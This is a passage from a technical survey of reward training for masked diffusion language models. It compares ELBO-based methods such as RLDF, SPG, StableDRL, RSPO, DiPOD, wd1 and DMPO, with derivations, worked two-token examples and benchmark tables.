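Evaluating every block in parallel takes memory proportional to the number of blocks. *LLaDA2.1* (2026), a successor to LLaDA2.0, avoids this by computing the contributions of all blocks in a single forward pass per masking level, which allowed ELBO-based training on long texts.

All of these methods still hide tokens at random, while the decoder fills them in by confidence. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback*, take the partly masked texts from the rollout itself. Scoring every step would take about 256 passes per answer, so their method, RLDF, selects 16 steps, which cost about as much as generating the answer. It prefers steps at which the model was unsure. If $u_k$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens revealed at step $k$, the step's weight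 in the draw is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{u_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_j/\tau}}.$$

With $\tau = 1$ and one token per step, the weight is inversely proportional to the token's probability. A token that the model chose with probability 0.3 has about three times the weight of one with probability 0.95. Over 80% of tokens have a probability of at least 0.9 when the decoder reveals them. The uncertain ones are often connecting words in mathematics and instruction verbs in code, at points where the answer can still continue in different ways.

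At each selected step, RLDF runs the denoiser on the recorded text and scores its predictions against the finished answer, including tokens that the decoder revealed only much later. Scoring just the tokens revealed next would match the rollout exactly, but it uses only 2% of the answer's tokens and caused spikes in the KL penalty. Scoring all the hidden tokens uses 62%, but some have probabilities near zero at that stage and dominate the gradient, whose norm averages 3,232. RLDF therefore drops tokens with a probability below 0.2, which leaves 13% of the tokens and a gradient norm of 8.1. Like diffu-GRPO, it treats the tokens it scores as independent, but it predicts them from a partly written answer instead of a blank one.

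He, Chen and colleagues trained LLaDA and Dream on the MATH training set with 256 positions. On MATH500, LLaDA's score rose from 36.4% to 43.8% and Dream's from 38.0% to 48.6%. On GSM8K, which they did not train on, LLaDA gained 1.3 points and Dream 11.3. Dream needed only about 100 training steps, and they suspect the training revived abilities it had inherited from Qwen2.5.

RLDF averages the loss over the 16 selected steps without dividing each step's loss by its chance of selection, so the result is a biased estimate of the loss over all 256 steps and favours uncertain ones. This bias seemed to help in the experiments. When a high $\tau$ made the selection nearly uniform, and the average therefore closer to the full loss, the reward collapsed after about 300 training steps. He, Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to repeated reinforcement of tokens that the model already predicted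 with confidence, which left too little variety in its answers.

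## Why a likelihood bound misleads reward training, and how it has been repaired

The variational gap depends on the denoiser's weights, so reward training can change it. An update meant to make a wrong answer less probable can instead lower the ELBO by widening the gap, leaving the answer as probable as before.

### Lowering the bound without lowering the probability

Write $g_\theta(x)$ for the variational gap of an answer. Then

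$$\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - g_\theta(x), \qquad \nabla\,\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x) = \nabla\log p_\theta(x) - \nabla g_\theta(x).$$

The policy gradient requires only $\nabla\log p_\theta(x)$. A method that replaces $\log p_\theta(x)$ with the ELBO also follows the gradient of the gap between them. Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *DiPOD* that this is worst for answers with negative advantage, because training can lower the ELBO by loosening the bound instead of making the answer less probable.

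Suppose the two-token answer "4", "2" from the earlier example is wrong. The decoder fills one position at a time in a uniformly random order. An update changes the denoiser's predictions as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "4" first, then "2" | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| "2" first, then "4" | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.25 | 0.2705 |
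| ELBO | −1.609 | −3.762 |
| Variational gap | 0.223 | 2.454 |

The ELBO has dropped by more than 2, which looks like a large success, but the model now gives the wrong answer slightly more often.

This happens because the log-likelihood and the ELBO weight the two orders differently. The gradient of the log-likelihood weights each order by its share of the answer's probability, 80% for the first and 20% for the second. The ELBO gives each order half the weight, however improbable the answer becomes under that order. As the answer's probability under the second order approaches zero, its overall probability falls only from 0.25 to 0.20, while the ELBO falls without limit.

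An update on this answer alone would normally lower the probability of both orders. But a denoiser uses the same weights for every context, and the batch also contains right answers. If "4", "7" is right, for example, its update raises the probability of filling in "4" first in a blank answer, and that is also the first step towards "4", "2".

Answers with positive advantage carry less risk. The ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood, so if an update raises the ELBO above −1.386, the answer's probability must be higher than 0.25. At most 0.223 of the rise can come from closing the gap between the two. But a falling ELBO puts no upper limit on the probability, and GRPO cannot avoid negative advantages because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Wang and colleagues likewise point out that replacing the log-likelihood with the ELBO gives a valid lower bound on the whole objective only if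 every reward is non-negative.

The error carries over to the importance ratio. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *GenPO++*, derive it for models that control robots with continuous actions, but the algebra is the same for text:

$$\frac{e^{\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x)}}{e^{\mathrm{ELBO}_{\text{old}}(x)}} = \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\; e^{\,g_{\text{old}}(x) - g_\theta(x)}.$$

The ELBO ratio equals the true ratio only if the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood stays the same. In the example, the true ratio is 1.08 but the ELBO ratio is 0.12. Clipping stops the update for a wrong answer once its ratio falls below 0.8, on the assumption that the answer has become improbable enough. Here it would stop the update even though the answer had become 8% more probable.

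Hu and colleagues also describe the extreme case, in which the gradient of the log-likelihood is zero and the update changes only the gap between the log-likelihood and its bound. Their solution is a policy that can be run backwards exactly, which makes the true ratio computable. It relies on continuous actions and doesn't transfer directly to masked tokens.

### Decoders that the bound does not describe

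Even a perfect estimate of the log-likelihood under random order would leave a mismatch between training and inference. An importance ratio corrects for old samples only if its denominator is the probability with which the decoder produced them. Tang and colleagues write the distribution of a confidence-based decoder as a product of two factors per step, the probability of choosing the positions to fill and the probability of the tokens placed there. The ELBO leaves out the choice of positions and averages over maskings that this decoder may never encounter. Tang and colleagues conclude that the ratio correction is ineffective, and their method, GDSD, avoids the ratio.

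Suppose the decoder in the example always fills the first position first, because the denoiser is more confident there. The wrong answer's probability then rises from 0.40 to 0.54, a ratio of 1.35. Random order gives a ratio of 1.08 and the ELBO gives 0.12, so using either would result in the wrong correction.

Closing the variational gap doesn't remove this mismatch either, because the standard test setting fills two positions per step. Even a denoiser with perfectly consistent predictions can then produce words that don't agree, such as "she sell".

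To measure how much it helps to bring the training masks closer to the decoder's, Wang and colleagues trained once with masks scattered over the whole answer and once with the blockwise masks described earlier. Blockwise masks raised the average Countdown score over three answer lengths from 62.8 to 69.9%, and from 45.4 to 69.3% in a variant of the method. On MATH500, the original method gained 1.5 points and the variant gained none. The models trained with blockwise masks kept their lead over models trained with other methods even when the decoder used a different block size or unmasked positions at random.

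### An upper bound for wrong answers

Wang and colleagues' method, sandwiched policy gradient (SPG), uses a different bound for each sign of the advantage. It raises the ELBO of answers with positive advantage and lowers an evidence upper bound, or EUBO, for the others:

$$J_{\text{SPG}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j:\,A_j\ge 0} A_j\,\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_j) + \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j:\,A_j<0} A_j\,\mathrm{EUBO}_\theta(x_j)\Big].$$

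Multiplying an upper bound by a negative number gives a lower bound, so the sum never exceeds the same objective with exact log-likelihoods.

The upper bound comes from an inequality about powers. If $p_\sigma$ is the probability of the answer under order $\sigma$, then for any $\alpha \ge 1$

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log \operatorname{mean}_\sigma(p_\sigma) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\log \operatorname{mean}_\sigma\big(p_\sigma^{\alpha}\big).$$

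The two sides are equal at $\alpha = 1$, and larger values give the most probable orders more weight. Neither side is computable for a long answer, because the average runs over all orders and lies inside the logarithm. SPG therefore uses an expression that treats each token separately:

$$\widetilde U_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{t,x_t}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\,\mathbf{1}[i\ \text{masked}]\;p_\theta(x_i\mid x_t)^{\alpha}\Big].$$

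Wang and colleagues prove that adding a constant makes this an upper bound on the log-likelihood. The constant doesn't depend on the weights, so it drops out of the gradient. The constant is zero if $\alpha$ is at least the length of the answer, but SPG uses $\alpha$ between 1 and 2 for answers of 256 tokens. Without the constant, the expression can lie below the log-likelihood and move in the opposite direction from it, as in the two-token example with $\alpha = 1.5$.

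| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True log-likelihood | −1.39 | −1.31 | +0.08 |
| ELBO | −1.61 | −3.76 | −2.15 |
| Upper bound over orders | −1.30 | −1.08 | +0.22 |
| SPG's token-by-token expression | −1.30 | −1.50 | −0.20 |

The upper bound over orders correctly rises. SPG's expression still falls, so the loophole is not fully closed, but it falls less than a tenth as much as the ELBO. Because of the power $\alpha$, making a token even less probable in a context where it is already improbable hardly lowers the expression. For example, the token "2" has a probability of 0.8 after "4" and 0.2 in a blank answer, and the gradient for this token puts 89% of its weight on the first context.

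SPG's upper-bound expression is also hard to estimate because its logarithm is outside the average. An estimate from a few draws is too low on average, and a reliable one needs many draws. For wrong answers, SPG therefore averages the expression with the ELBO, which is easier to estimate. Wang and colleagues prove that the best mixture has a lower gradient variance than either bound alone, but they used equal shares instead of searching for the best ones.

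Their ablation changes only the treatment of answers with negative advantage. The scores are percentages averaged over three answer lengths, and the Sudoku prompts include three solved examples.

| Treatment of negative advantages | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| Upper bound | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
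| Mixture | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Replacing the ELBO with the mixture adds between 1.0 and 7.6 points. Leaving out the wrong answers has a larger effect, lowering the score on Countdown by 21.6 points compared with using the ELBO. Lowering the ELBO must therefore have made wrong answers less probable much of the time, despite the loophole. On Sudoku, the reward rose quickly with the ELBO but levelled off early, while training with the upper bound alone was slower and less stable but reached a higher reward.

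### Limiting the size of the updates

Two other methods keep the ELBO but limit how much any one answer can influence the update. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce StableDRL in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* to address noise in the importance ratio, which ordinary clipping leaves unlimited for wrong answers. They saw estimated ratios as high as 100,000 for a single answer. In their account, one such ratio causes a very large update, which moves the model away from the one that produced the batch. This makes later ratios more variable and extreme values more likely. When they trained all the weights of a diffusion model with GRPO, the reward collapsed after about 300 steps.

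StableDRL clips every ratio on both sides, whatever the sign of the advantage, and divides by the sum of the clipped ratios instead of the group size:

$$\frac{\sum_{j} w_j\,A_j\,\nabla\,\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_j)}{\sum_{j} w_j}, \qquad w_j = \operatorname{clip}(\hat\rho_j,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon).$$

The result is a weighted average of the individual answers' contributions, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the sum of the weights is always within 20% of the group size, so the new divisor can change the length of the update by at most a quarter. Most of the protection in that case must come from the clipping.

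Training stayed stable for more than 1,000 steps. On LLaDA, StableDRL scored 91.5% on Sudoku, 83.5% on Countdown, 84.2% on GSM8K and 41.8% on MATH500, between 1.2 and 2.5 points above the better of ESPO and SPG on each task. Zhong and colleagues also extended StableDRL to models that generate block by block. On one of these, SDAR-8B, it raised the MATH500 score from 75.4% to 79.2%.

One of their experiments suggests that noise in the ratio can't be the only problem. The reward also collapsed when they fixed every ratio at 1, which removes that noise completely. That leaves the gradient of the ELBO itself, which has its own noise, depends on the gap and is mismatched with the decoder. StableDRL also reduces to a fixed ratio at $\varepsilon = 0$. If the other settings were the same, the clipped ratios must still have carried some useful information about how far the model had moved.

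*Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives each answer a target instead of pushing it in the same direction indefinitely. The method, RSPO, starts from the reward-tilted distribution $p^*$, whose log-ratio to the reference model is $r(x)/\beta - \log Z$. Subtracting the average over a group of answers to the same prompt removes $\log Z$. The rewards then determine how much the log-probability of each answer should rise relative to the others. With $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the log-probability of a right answer with reward 1 should rise by exactly 2 more than that of a wrong answer with reward 0.

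RSPO measures the current change by the difference in ELBOs per token, $d_j = [\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_j) - \mathrm{ELBO}_{\text{ref}}(x_j)]/n$, and subtracts the group average $\bar d$. It then replaces the advantage in the update with

$$w_j = A_j - \gamma\,(d_j - \bar d),$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed coefficient. The weight shrinks as the answer approaches its target, $A_j/\gamma$, and changes sign beyond it. At the start of training all the differences are zero, so the first update is the same as with ordinary advantages. Yu and colleagues prove that each step follows the gradient of a squared-error objective with the same target, but they don't prove that training converges.

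RSPO's main setting, $\gamma = 0.01$, makes the targets very distant, since an advantage of 0.75 corresponds to a rise of 75 in the average log-probability per token relative to the group. Log-probabilities can't exceed zero, so a right answer could reach that target only if the ELBOs of other answers fell enormously. In the two-token example, the ELBO fell by about 1.1 per token, which would change a weight of −0.25 to about −0.24 before centring, so RSPO would have done almost nothing to prevent that update. The correction becomes noticeable only for extreme changes in the ELBO, which can come from noisy estimates or from ELBOs that fall without limit.

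The Sudoku ablation fits this reading. Without the correction, scores within a batch spread widely and the reward settled at a lower level. With $\gamma = 0.01$ the spread was smallest and the reward highest, while $\gamma = 1$ held back learning. With 256 positions, RSPO reached 92.1% on Sudoku and 78.8% on Countdown, compared with 25.6% and 52.0% for the best baselines in the same table. The table omits SPG and ESPO, whose reported Sudoku scores were already far above 25.6%. On GSM8K with 512 positions, RSPO scored 80.6%, below several older methods.

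### Keeping the gap small during training

None of these methods directly closes the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood. Jiang and colleagues propose closing it throughout training. They describe a "double drift" in which the ELBO moves away from the log-likelihood, and the update then moves away from the true policy gradient. Their simplest example is flow policy optimisation (FPO), a method from robot control that multiplies the gradient of the ELBO by the advantage.

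The gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO is never negative, so zero is its minimum, and its gradient there is also zero. The ELBO and the log-likelihood therefore have the same gradient wherever the gap is zero. Jiang and colleagues call an update rule adequate if it matches the policy gradient whenever the gap is zero. FPO is adequate, and so is SPG with an exact upper bound. SPG's objective is guaranteed to be a lower bound, but that isn't enough on its own, because the gradient of a lower bound can still point in the wrong direction. Pre-training maximises the ELBO, so Jiang and colleagues expect a small gap and reliable updates at the start, but nothing in reward training keeps the gap small.

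Their remedy is self-distillation, which trains the model on its own answers without using the reward. Suppose that a frozen copy of the current model, $p_{\text{old}}$, generates answers and training maximises their average ELBO. That average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{old}}}\big[\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x)\big] = \text{constant} - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{old}}}\big[g_\theta(x)\big].$$

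The best possible result is a model that gives every answer the same probability as before but has no gap. DiPOD alternates this step with ordinary policy updates.

Distilling to the end before every update would take too long, so the practical version adds a small ELBO term to each update. If $u_j$ is the contribution of answer $j$ under FPO or SPG, the new update is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[u_j + \kappa\,\nabla\,\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_j)\big],$$

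with $\kappa = 0.05$ in the main language experiments. For FPO without clipping, this is the same as adding 0.05 to every advantage. If two answers out of eight are right and the advantages are not standardised, they change from 0.75 and −0.25 to 0.80 and −0.20.

With exact log-likelihoods, adding a constant to every advantage would change nothing on average. With the ELBO it does, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla\,\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(x)\big]}_{=\,0} - \;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla g_\theta(x)\big].$$

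The added term raises the ELBO of every sampled answer, right or wrong. Its effects on the likelihoods cancel out when averaged over the model's own answers, leaving only a smaller gap between the ELBO and the likelihood. Raising the ELBO in this way can therefore stabilise reward training, although lowering it for wrong answers can mislead the training.

The cancellation is exact only if the answers come from the distribution the ELBO describes. When they come from a confidence-based decoder, the added term also trains the random-order model to imitate that decoder. This could reduce the training-inference mismatch, but it could also make the answers less varied. Jiang and colleagues kept SPG's sampling temperature of 0.9, which the original SPG experiments lowered to 0.3 for Sudoku. Temperatures below 1 favour tokens that are already probable, so training on such samples tends to make the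 model more confident. The experiments don't separate these effects from the effect of the smaller gap.

The theorem behind DiPOD covers the alternating version. If each distillation step comes within $\delta$ of the best possible average ELBO and the learning rate is small enough, every policy update raises the expected reward unless the true gradient is already of order $\sqrt{\delta}$. If training stops after a distillation step, the average gap is at most $\delta$. The square root appears because a smooth function $g$ that is never negative can't be steep where it is close to zero. If $L$ limits how fast its gradient changes, then $\|\nabla g\|^2 \le 2Lg$.

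The proof assumes that the expected reward varies smoothly with the weights and that the error of the update rule shrinks with the gap. The network must also be able to represent, with no gap, every model reached in training, and distillation must come close to the best value each time. For SPG, the gap of the upper bound has to shrink too. The guarantee for the whole cycle also requires distillation to leave the distribution of answers unchanged, since otherwise it could lose reward that the next update only partly regains. The practical version takes one small step towards a smaller gap at each update, so the theorem explains its design but doesn't guarantee that it works.

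#### Tests of DiPOD

Jiang and colleagues measured the gap directly in a toy model that writes two tokens, each "A" or "B", in random order. Six numbers describe all of its predictions, and the gap starts at zero for every answer. The rewards are 0.8 for AA, 0.7 for BA and 1 for both AB and BB. They ran 1,500 updates with exact gradients. The gap grew substantially under FPO and less under SPG, and adding the DiPOD term kept it small in both cases. Reward training can therefore create the gap even without sampling noise.

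For LLaDA, the evidence is the final score, because a 256-token answer can be generated in too many orders to enumerate. The figures are percentages, measured with 256 positions, 128 steps and no solved examples in the prompt.

| | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO | 81.50 | 36.60 | 12.50 | 6.88 |
| FPO with DiPOD | 83.24 | 37.00 | 75.39 | 25.78 |
| SPG | 84.23 | 37.80 | 51.95 | 25.12 |
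| SPG with DiPOD | 84.91 | 40.00 | 80.08 | 97.56 |

LLaDA scored 16.8% on Countdown before training. Plain FPO lowered that score, but FPO with DiPOD raised it to 75.39%. The gains on GSM8K and MATH500 are at most 2.2 points. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the fixed answer length limits progress on these two benchmarks, because harder problems need longer reasoning.

The large gains are less certain than they look. Jiang and colleagues note that results can differ substantially between random seeds, and they used the seeds from SPG's code for both methods. Sudoku runs tended to end near 25%, 40% or 100%, so a single run that reaches the highest level is weak evidence of the average. At other answer lengths, DiPOD often did worse than SPG alone.

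| | Countdown, 128 | Countdown, 256 | Countdown, 512 | Sudoku, 128 | Sudoku, 256 | Sudoku, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPG | 68.80 | 51.95 | 70.30 | 44.40 | 25.12 | 40.62 |
| SPG with DiPOD | 44.53 | 80.08 | 55.47 | 25.02 | 97.56 | 36.42 |

On Countdown, SPG alone averages higher, at 63.7% against 60.0%. Its score with 256 positions is also unusually low compared with the 70.7% that Wang and colleagues reported for SPG at that length.

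The coefficient $\kappa$ has a narrow useful range. On Countdown, with the seed held fixed, the score was 55.5% at $\kappa = 0.03$, 80.1% at 0.05, 71.1% at 0.06 and 52.7% at 0.07. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the gap would grow if the term were too weak, and that the term would outweigh the reward if it were too strong, but neither effect obviously explains a peak this sharp. Each value was run only once, so variation between runs could explain part of the peak.

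Separate evidence comes from robotics, where Jiang and colleagues used an improved version of FPO to train a simulated humanoid to follow recorded movements. The robot learned faster on all six movements when they added a single distillation stage of about 95 seconds before the roughly four-hour run. This policy started from random weights, so pre-training had not made its gap small.

Keeping the gap small may also be worthwhile in itself. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Variational Lens to RL in Diffusion Models* that users of a language model need a small gap to change the decoding order or the number of steps after training. They consider this less important for a robot that only has to perform one task well. DiPOD's language results don't yet test the argument because they cover only one decoding scheme.

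## Training on high-reward answers by weighted likelihood

A simpler approach keeps the pre-training loss and changes only the data. The trainer samples answers from the model, scores them, and trains the model to raise their ELBOs, giving more weight to answers with higher rewards. With equal weights, this would be ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own output. Positive weights never push a bound down, so they avoid the loophole described in the previous section. But the model learns little from its failures this way, and the main methods of this kind now use negative weights as well.

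### From the tilted distribution to a weighted loss

Take the reward-tilted distribution with the sampling model as its starting point, $p^*(x) = p_{\text{old}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}/Z$. A trainer with samples from $p^*$ could simply fine-tune on them, which minimises the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta)$. Samples from $p_{\text{old}}$ also work if each one carries the weight $p^*(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$:

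$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta) = \text{constant} - \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{old}}}\big[e^{r(x)/\beta}\log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

The weight depends on the reward and $Z$, but not on the current model. Estimating $Z$ from a group of $G$ answers and replacing the log-likelihood with the ELBO gives the practical loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{G} w_j\,\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_j), \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{r_j/\beta}}{\sum_k e^{r_k/\beta}}.$$

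This loss has no importance ratio under the current model. *wd1* (Tang, Dolga and colleagues, 2025) proves that an error in the log-likelihood therefore changes the loss at most in proportion to the error, whereas it can change a loss with a ratio exponentially. The weights also stay valid as the model changes, so a batch can be used for many updates.

The ELBO is a sound replacement here, as in DiPOD's self-distillation, because raising it on samples from $p^*$ reduces the sum of $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta)$ and the average variational gap. Neither term can be negative, so a low loss means both a good match and a small gap. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same fact in terms of trajectories, stating that the weighted ELBO is an exact KL divergence between distributions over trajectories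 but only a bound for finished answers. Tilt matching, covered in a later section, is formally related to this loss.

Maximising reward with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p^*)$. The forward and reverse divergences have the same optimum if the model can represent $p^*$, but not otherwise. Suppose $p^*$ produces "she sells" and "they sell" half of the time each, and the decoder fills both positions in one step. Minimising the forward divergence gives each word probability 0.5, so the model covers both sentences but makes a grammatical mistake in half of its outputs. Minimising the reverse divergence makes the model always write the same correct sentence. Zhu and colleagues prefer the forward direction because it preserves variety, but the example shows that this can reduce accuracy when a decoder fills several positions at once.

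### What positive weights leave out

Choosing the temperature $\beta$ requires a compromise. Suppose two of eight answers are right, and right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0. The effective sample size, $(\sum_j w_j)^2/\sum_j w_j^2$, is the number of equally weighted answers that would give an equally precise average.

| $\beta$ | Weight of a right answer relative to a wrong one | Effective sample size | Share of the weight on wrong answers |
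|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.0 | 0.01% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the update uses two answers and ignores the other six, which took just as long to generate. At $\beta = 1$, all eight count, but more than half of the weight goes to wrong answers, making them more probable. If all eight are wrong, each has a weight of 1/8 at any $\beta$, and the update reinforces all of them.

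With enough samples, giving wrong answers a small positive weight would not matter. Training would raise right answers more strongly, and because probabilities add up to 1, the wrong ones would fall. Zhu and colleagues argue that with a small group of samples, the model can instead raise the probability of every answer it has sampled at the expense of those it has not, some of which may be right. In their Sudoku experiment, training with positive weights alone did not improve the reward.

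The loss also includes only answers that were sampled. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight samples contains no correct answer 92% of the time. Ma and colleagues similarly argue that, for diffusion models in general, reward-weighted fine-tuning has difficulty finding solutions unlike those in its data, and selecting good samples works only if the model already produces them often enough. They present reinforcement learning as the solution, but GRPO also trains only on the model's own rollouts, so it has the same problem.

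It is less certain whether repeated rounds narrow the output. With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, $k$ rounds lead to a distribution proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{k\,r(x)/\beta}$, where $p_0$ is the starting model. With $\beta = 1$, a model that is right 20% of the time would be right 97% of the time after five rounds, and equally rewarded answers would keep their relative probabilities. With small groups, chance can change those relative probabilities. If two solution methods are equally common and a group contains two right answers, both use the same method half of the time, and the update then reinforces only that method. Over many rounds, this random variation could eliminate one method.

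This loss of variety is still a conjecture for weighted likelihood. Zhu and colleagues found that the average entropy of the denoiser's predictions during generation stayed higher with their method than with diffu-GRPO. This result is encouraging, but entropy isn't a count of distinct correct solutions, and the two methods also differ in how they estimate likelihoods. A later section discusses trajectory locking, a related problem, and TraFL, an objective designed to prevent it.

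### Separate weights for good and bad answers

Tang and colleagues' method, wd1, adds a second set of weights that grows as the advantage falls:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wd1}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{G}\big(w_j^+ - w_j^-\big)\log p_\theta(x_j), \qquad w_j^{\pm} = \frac{e^{\pm\psi A_j}}{\sum_k e^{\pm\psi A_k}}.$$

The method doesn't standardise the advantages, and $\psi$ is 1 in the benchmark experiments. In the example with two right answers out of eight, each right answer has a net weight of 0.183 and each wrong one −0.061. If all rewards are equal, the two sets of weights cancel and the group has no effect.

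These numbers are almost the same as ordinary advantages. For moderate rewards,

$$w_j^+ - w_j^- \approx \frac{2\psi}{G}\,A_j,$$

which gives 0.188 and −0.063 in the example. With a yes-or-no reward the proportions even match exactly, because the net weights add up to zero and take only two values. Although the derivation starts from a different objective, wd1 is therefore close to a policy gradient without an importance ratio. Its practical differences from diffu-GRPO are that it has no ratio, no clipping and, in the experiments, no penalty for leaving the reference model. It uses the same one-pass likelihood estimate.

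Tang and colleagues tested the negative weights by leaving them out. The figures are percentages of problems solved with 256 positions, using checkpoints from the first 5,000 training steps.

| | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.7 | 32.4 | 19.5 | 6.7 |
| Positive weights only | 65.7 | 29.4 | 13.7 | 6.7 |
| Positive and negative weights | 80.8 | 34.4 | 51.2 | 25.2 |

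Training with positive weights alone made the model worse on three of the four tasks, but these weights favored high-reward answers only weakly. The Sudoku reward is the fraction of empty cells filled correctly, so with $\psi = 1$ a perfect grid has at most 2.7 times the weight of a completely wrong one. We can't tell from this experiment how well positive weights would do if they favored high-reward answers more strongly.

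Results also depend on the balance between the two sets. On Sudoku, equal shares gave 25.6%, a 60:40 mix of positive and negative gave 14.1%, and a 40:60 mix gave 11.8%. Small changes in the shares have large effects because the positive and negative weights nearly cancel. In the example with two right answers, the 60:40 mix almost removes the penalty on wrong answers, leaving them with a weight of −0.007. The 40:60 mix makes the penalty nearly as large as the reward for right answers, at −0.054 against 0.062.

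With 12,500 training steps, wd1 reached 76.4% on Sudoku, compared with 16.1% for Tang and colleagues' own run of diffu-GRPO. On GSM8K and MATH500 with 256 positions, the two methods scored within 0.1 points of each other. Each round of eight updates took 81 seconds with wd1 and 104 with diffu-GRPO, partly because wd1 needs likelihoods only from the current model.

#### Learning from unfinished answers

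The extension wd1++ also uses the full answer that the denoiser predicts at each step, including the tokens that the decoder masks again. The verifier scores these intermediate answers too, and they join the group. For a step $l$ out of $L$, with partly masked text $x_l$ and predicted answer $\hat{x}_l$, the contribution to the loss is

$$-\frac{L}{l}\,\big(w^+ - w^-\big)\,\log p_\theta(\hat{x}_l \mid x_l).$$

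The group becomes much larger without extra generation, and the denoiser trains on texts that the decoder reached. A problem whose final answers are all wrong can still provide a signal if one of the intermediate answers was right.

After only 20 training steps and 1,280 rollouts, wd1++ solved 84.5% of GSM8K and 44.2% of MATH500. The competing method MDPO needed 19,200 rollouts to reach 83.4% and 43.4%. Tang and colleagues attribute the speed mainly to the exponential weights, but with a yes-or-no verifier these only rescale the advantages. Most of the gain on MATH500 came without the intermediate answers. Plain wd1 rose from 39.0% to 43.6% when Tang and colleagues trained all the model's weights instead of a small set of added ones and improved the system prompt and answer parser. wd1++, which adds the intermediate answers, scored only 0.6 points higher, or three more problems out of 500.

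### Matching the distribution with a baseline

Distribution matching policy optimisation (DMPO), the method of Zhu and colleagues, starts from the reference model instead of the sampling model. Its weights therefore include a ratio between the two:

$$w_j = \frac{G\,e^{\ell_j}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k}}, \qquad \ell_j = \frac{r_j}{\beta} + \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_j;\sigma_j)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_j;\sigma_j)}.$$

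Here $p(x_j;\sigma_j)$ is the product of the token probabilities along $\sigma_j$, the order in which the decoder filled in the answer. This product is computable because it covers a single order. Both models stay frozen, so the trainer computes the ratio only once per batch.

The ratio gives less weight to answers that the model already produces more often than the reference model does. When the sampling model reaches the tilted distribution, the ratio exactly offsets the reward, and every weight is 1. DMPO subtracts a baseline from the weights, so that answers below it have a negative weight. Zhu and colleagues tried three baselines:

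- The group baseline is 1, the average weight.
- The individual baseline computes the weights again with the sign of the reward reversed, which penalises poor answers more heavily.
- The model baseline is $G\,e^{m_j}/\sum_k e^{m_k}$, where $m_j$ is the log-ratio of the current model to the sampling model.

Only some of these baselines are consistent with matching a distribution. Once the model reaches the target $p^*$, the group baseline cancels every weight and the update stops. The model baseline also cancels the weights there if the batch is fresh. The individual baseline doesn't cancel them, because reversing the reward leaves a term of $-2r_j/\beta$ in the exponent, so the update continues to favour high rewards.

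All three raised the reward on Sudoku, where training without a baseline had failed. Zhu and colleagues also tried a loss that trains the model to tell target samples from old ones. With this loss, the model learned fastest in the first 1,000 steps, but training then became unstable. This loss also needs the ratio between the current and sampling models, which the weighted loss does not need.

The main results use 256 positions and 256 decoding steps. The d1 row includes supervised fine-tuning before the reward training.

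| | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA before training | 79.8 | 35.0 | 14.5 | 6.1 |
| d1 | 81.4 | 36.6 | 26.6 | 11.0 |
| DMPO | 82.4 | 38.2 | 80.9 | 63.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DMPO | 84.0 | 40.0 | 67.2 | 25.7 |

DMPO's 63.8% on Sudoku is a fragile result. Fine-tuning the model first lowered the score by 38 points, and starting from LLaDA 1.5 gave 24.5%. Both of those runs used the individual baseline instead of the group baseline, so either the starting model or the baseline could be responsible. *GDSD* lists only 24.6% for DMPO at the same length. Many of the DiPOD experiments on Sudoku also stopped near 25%.

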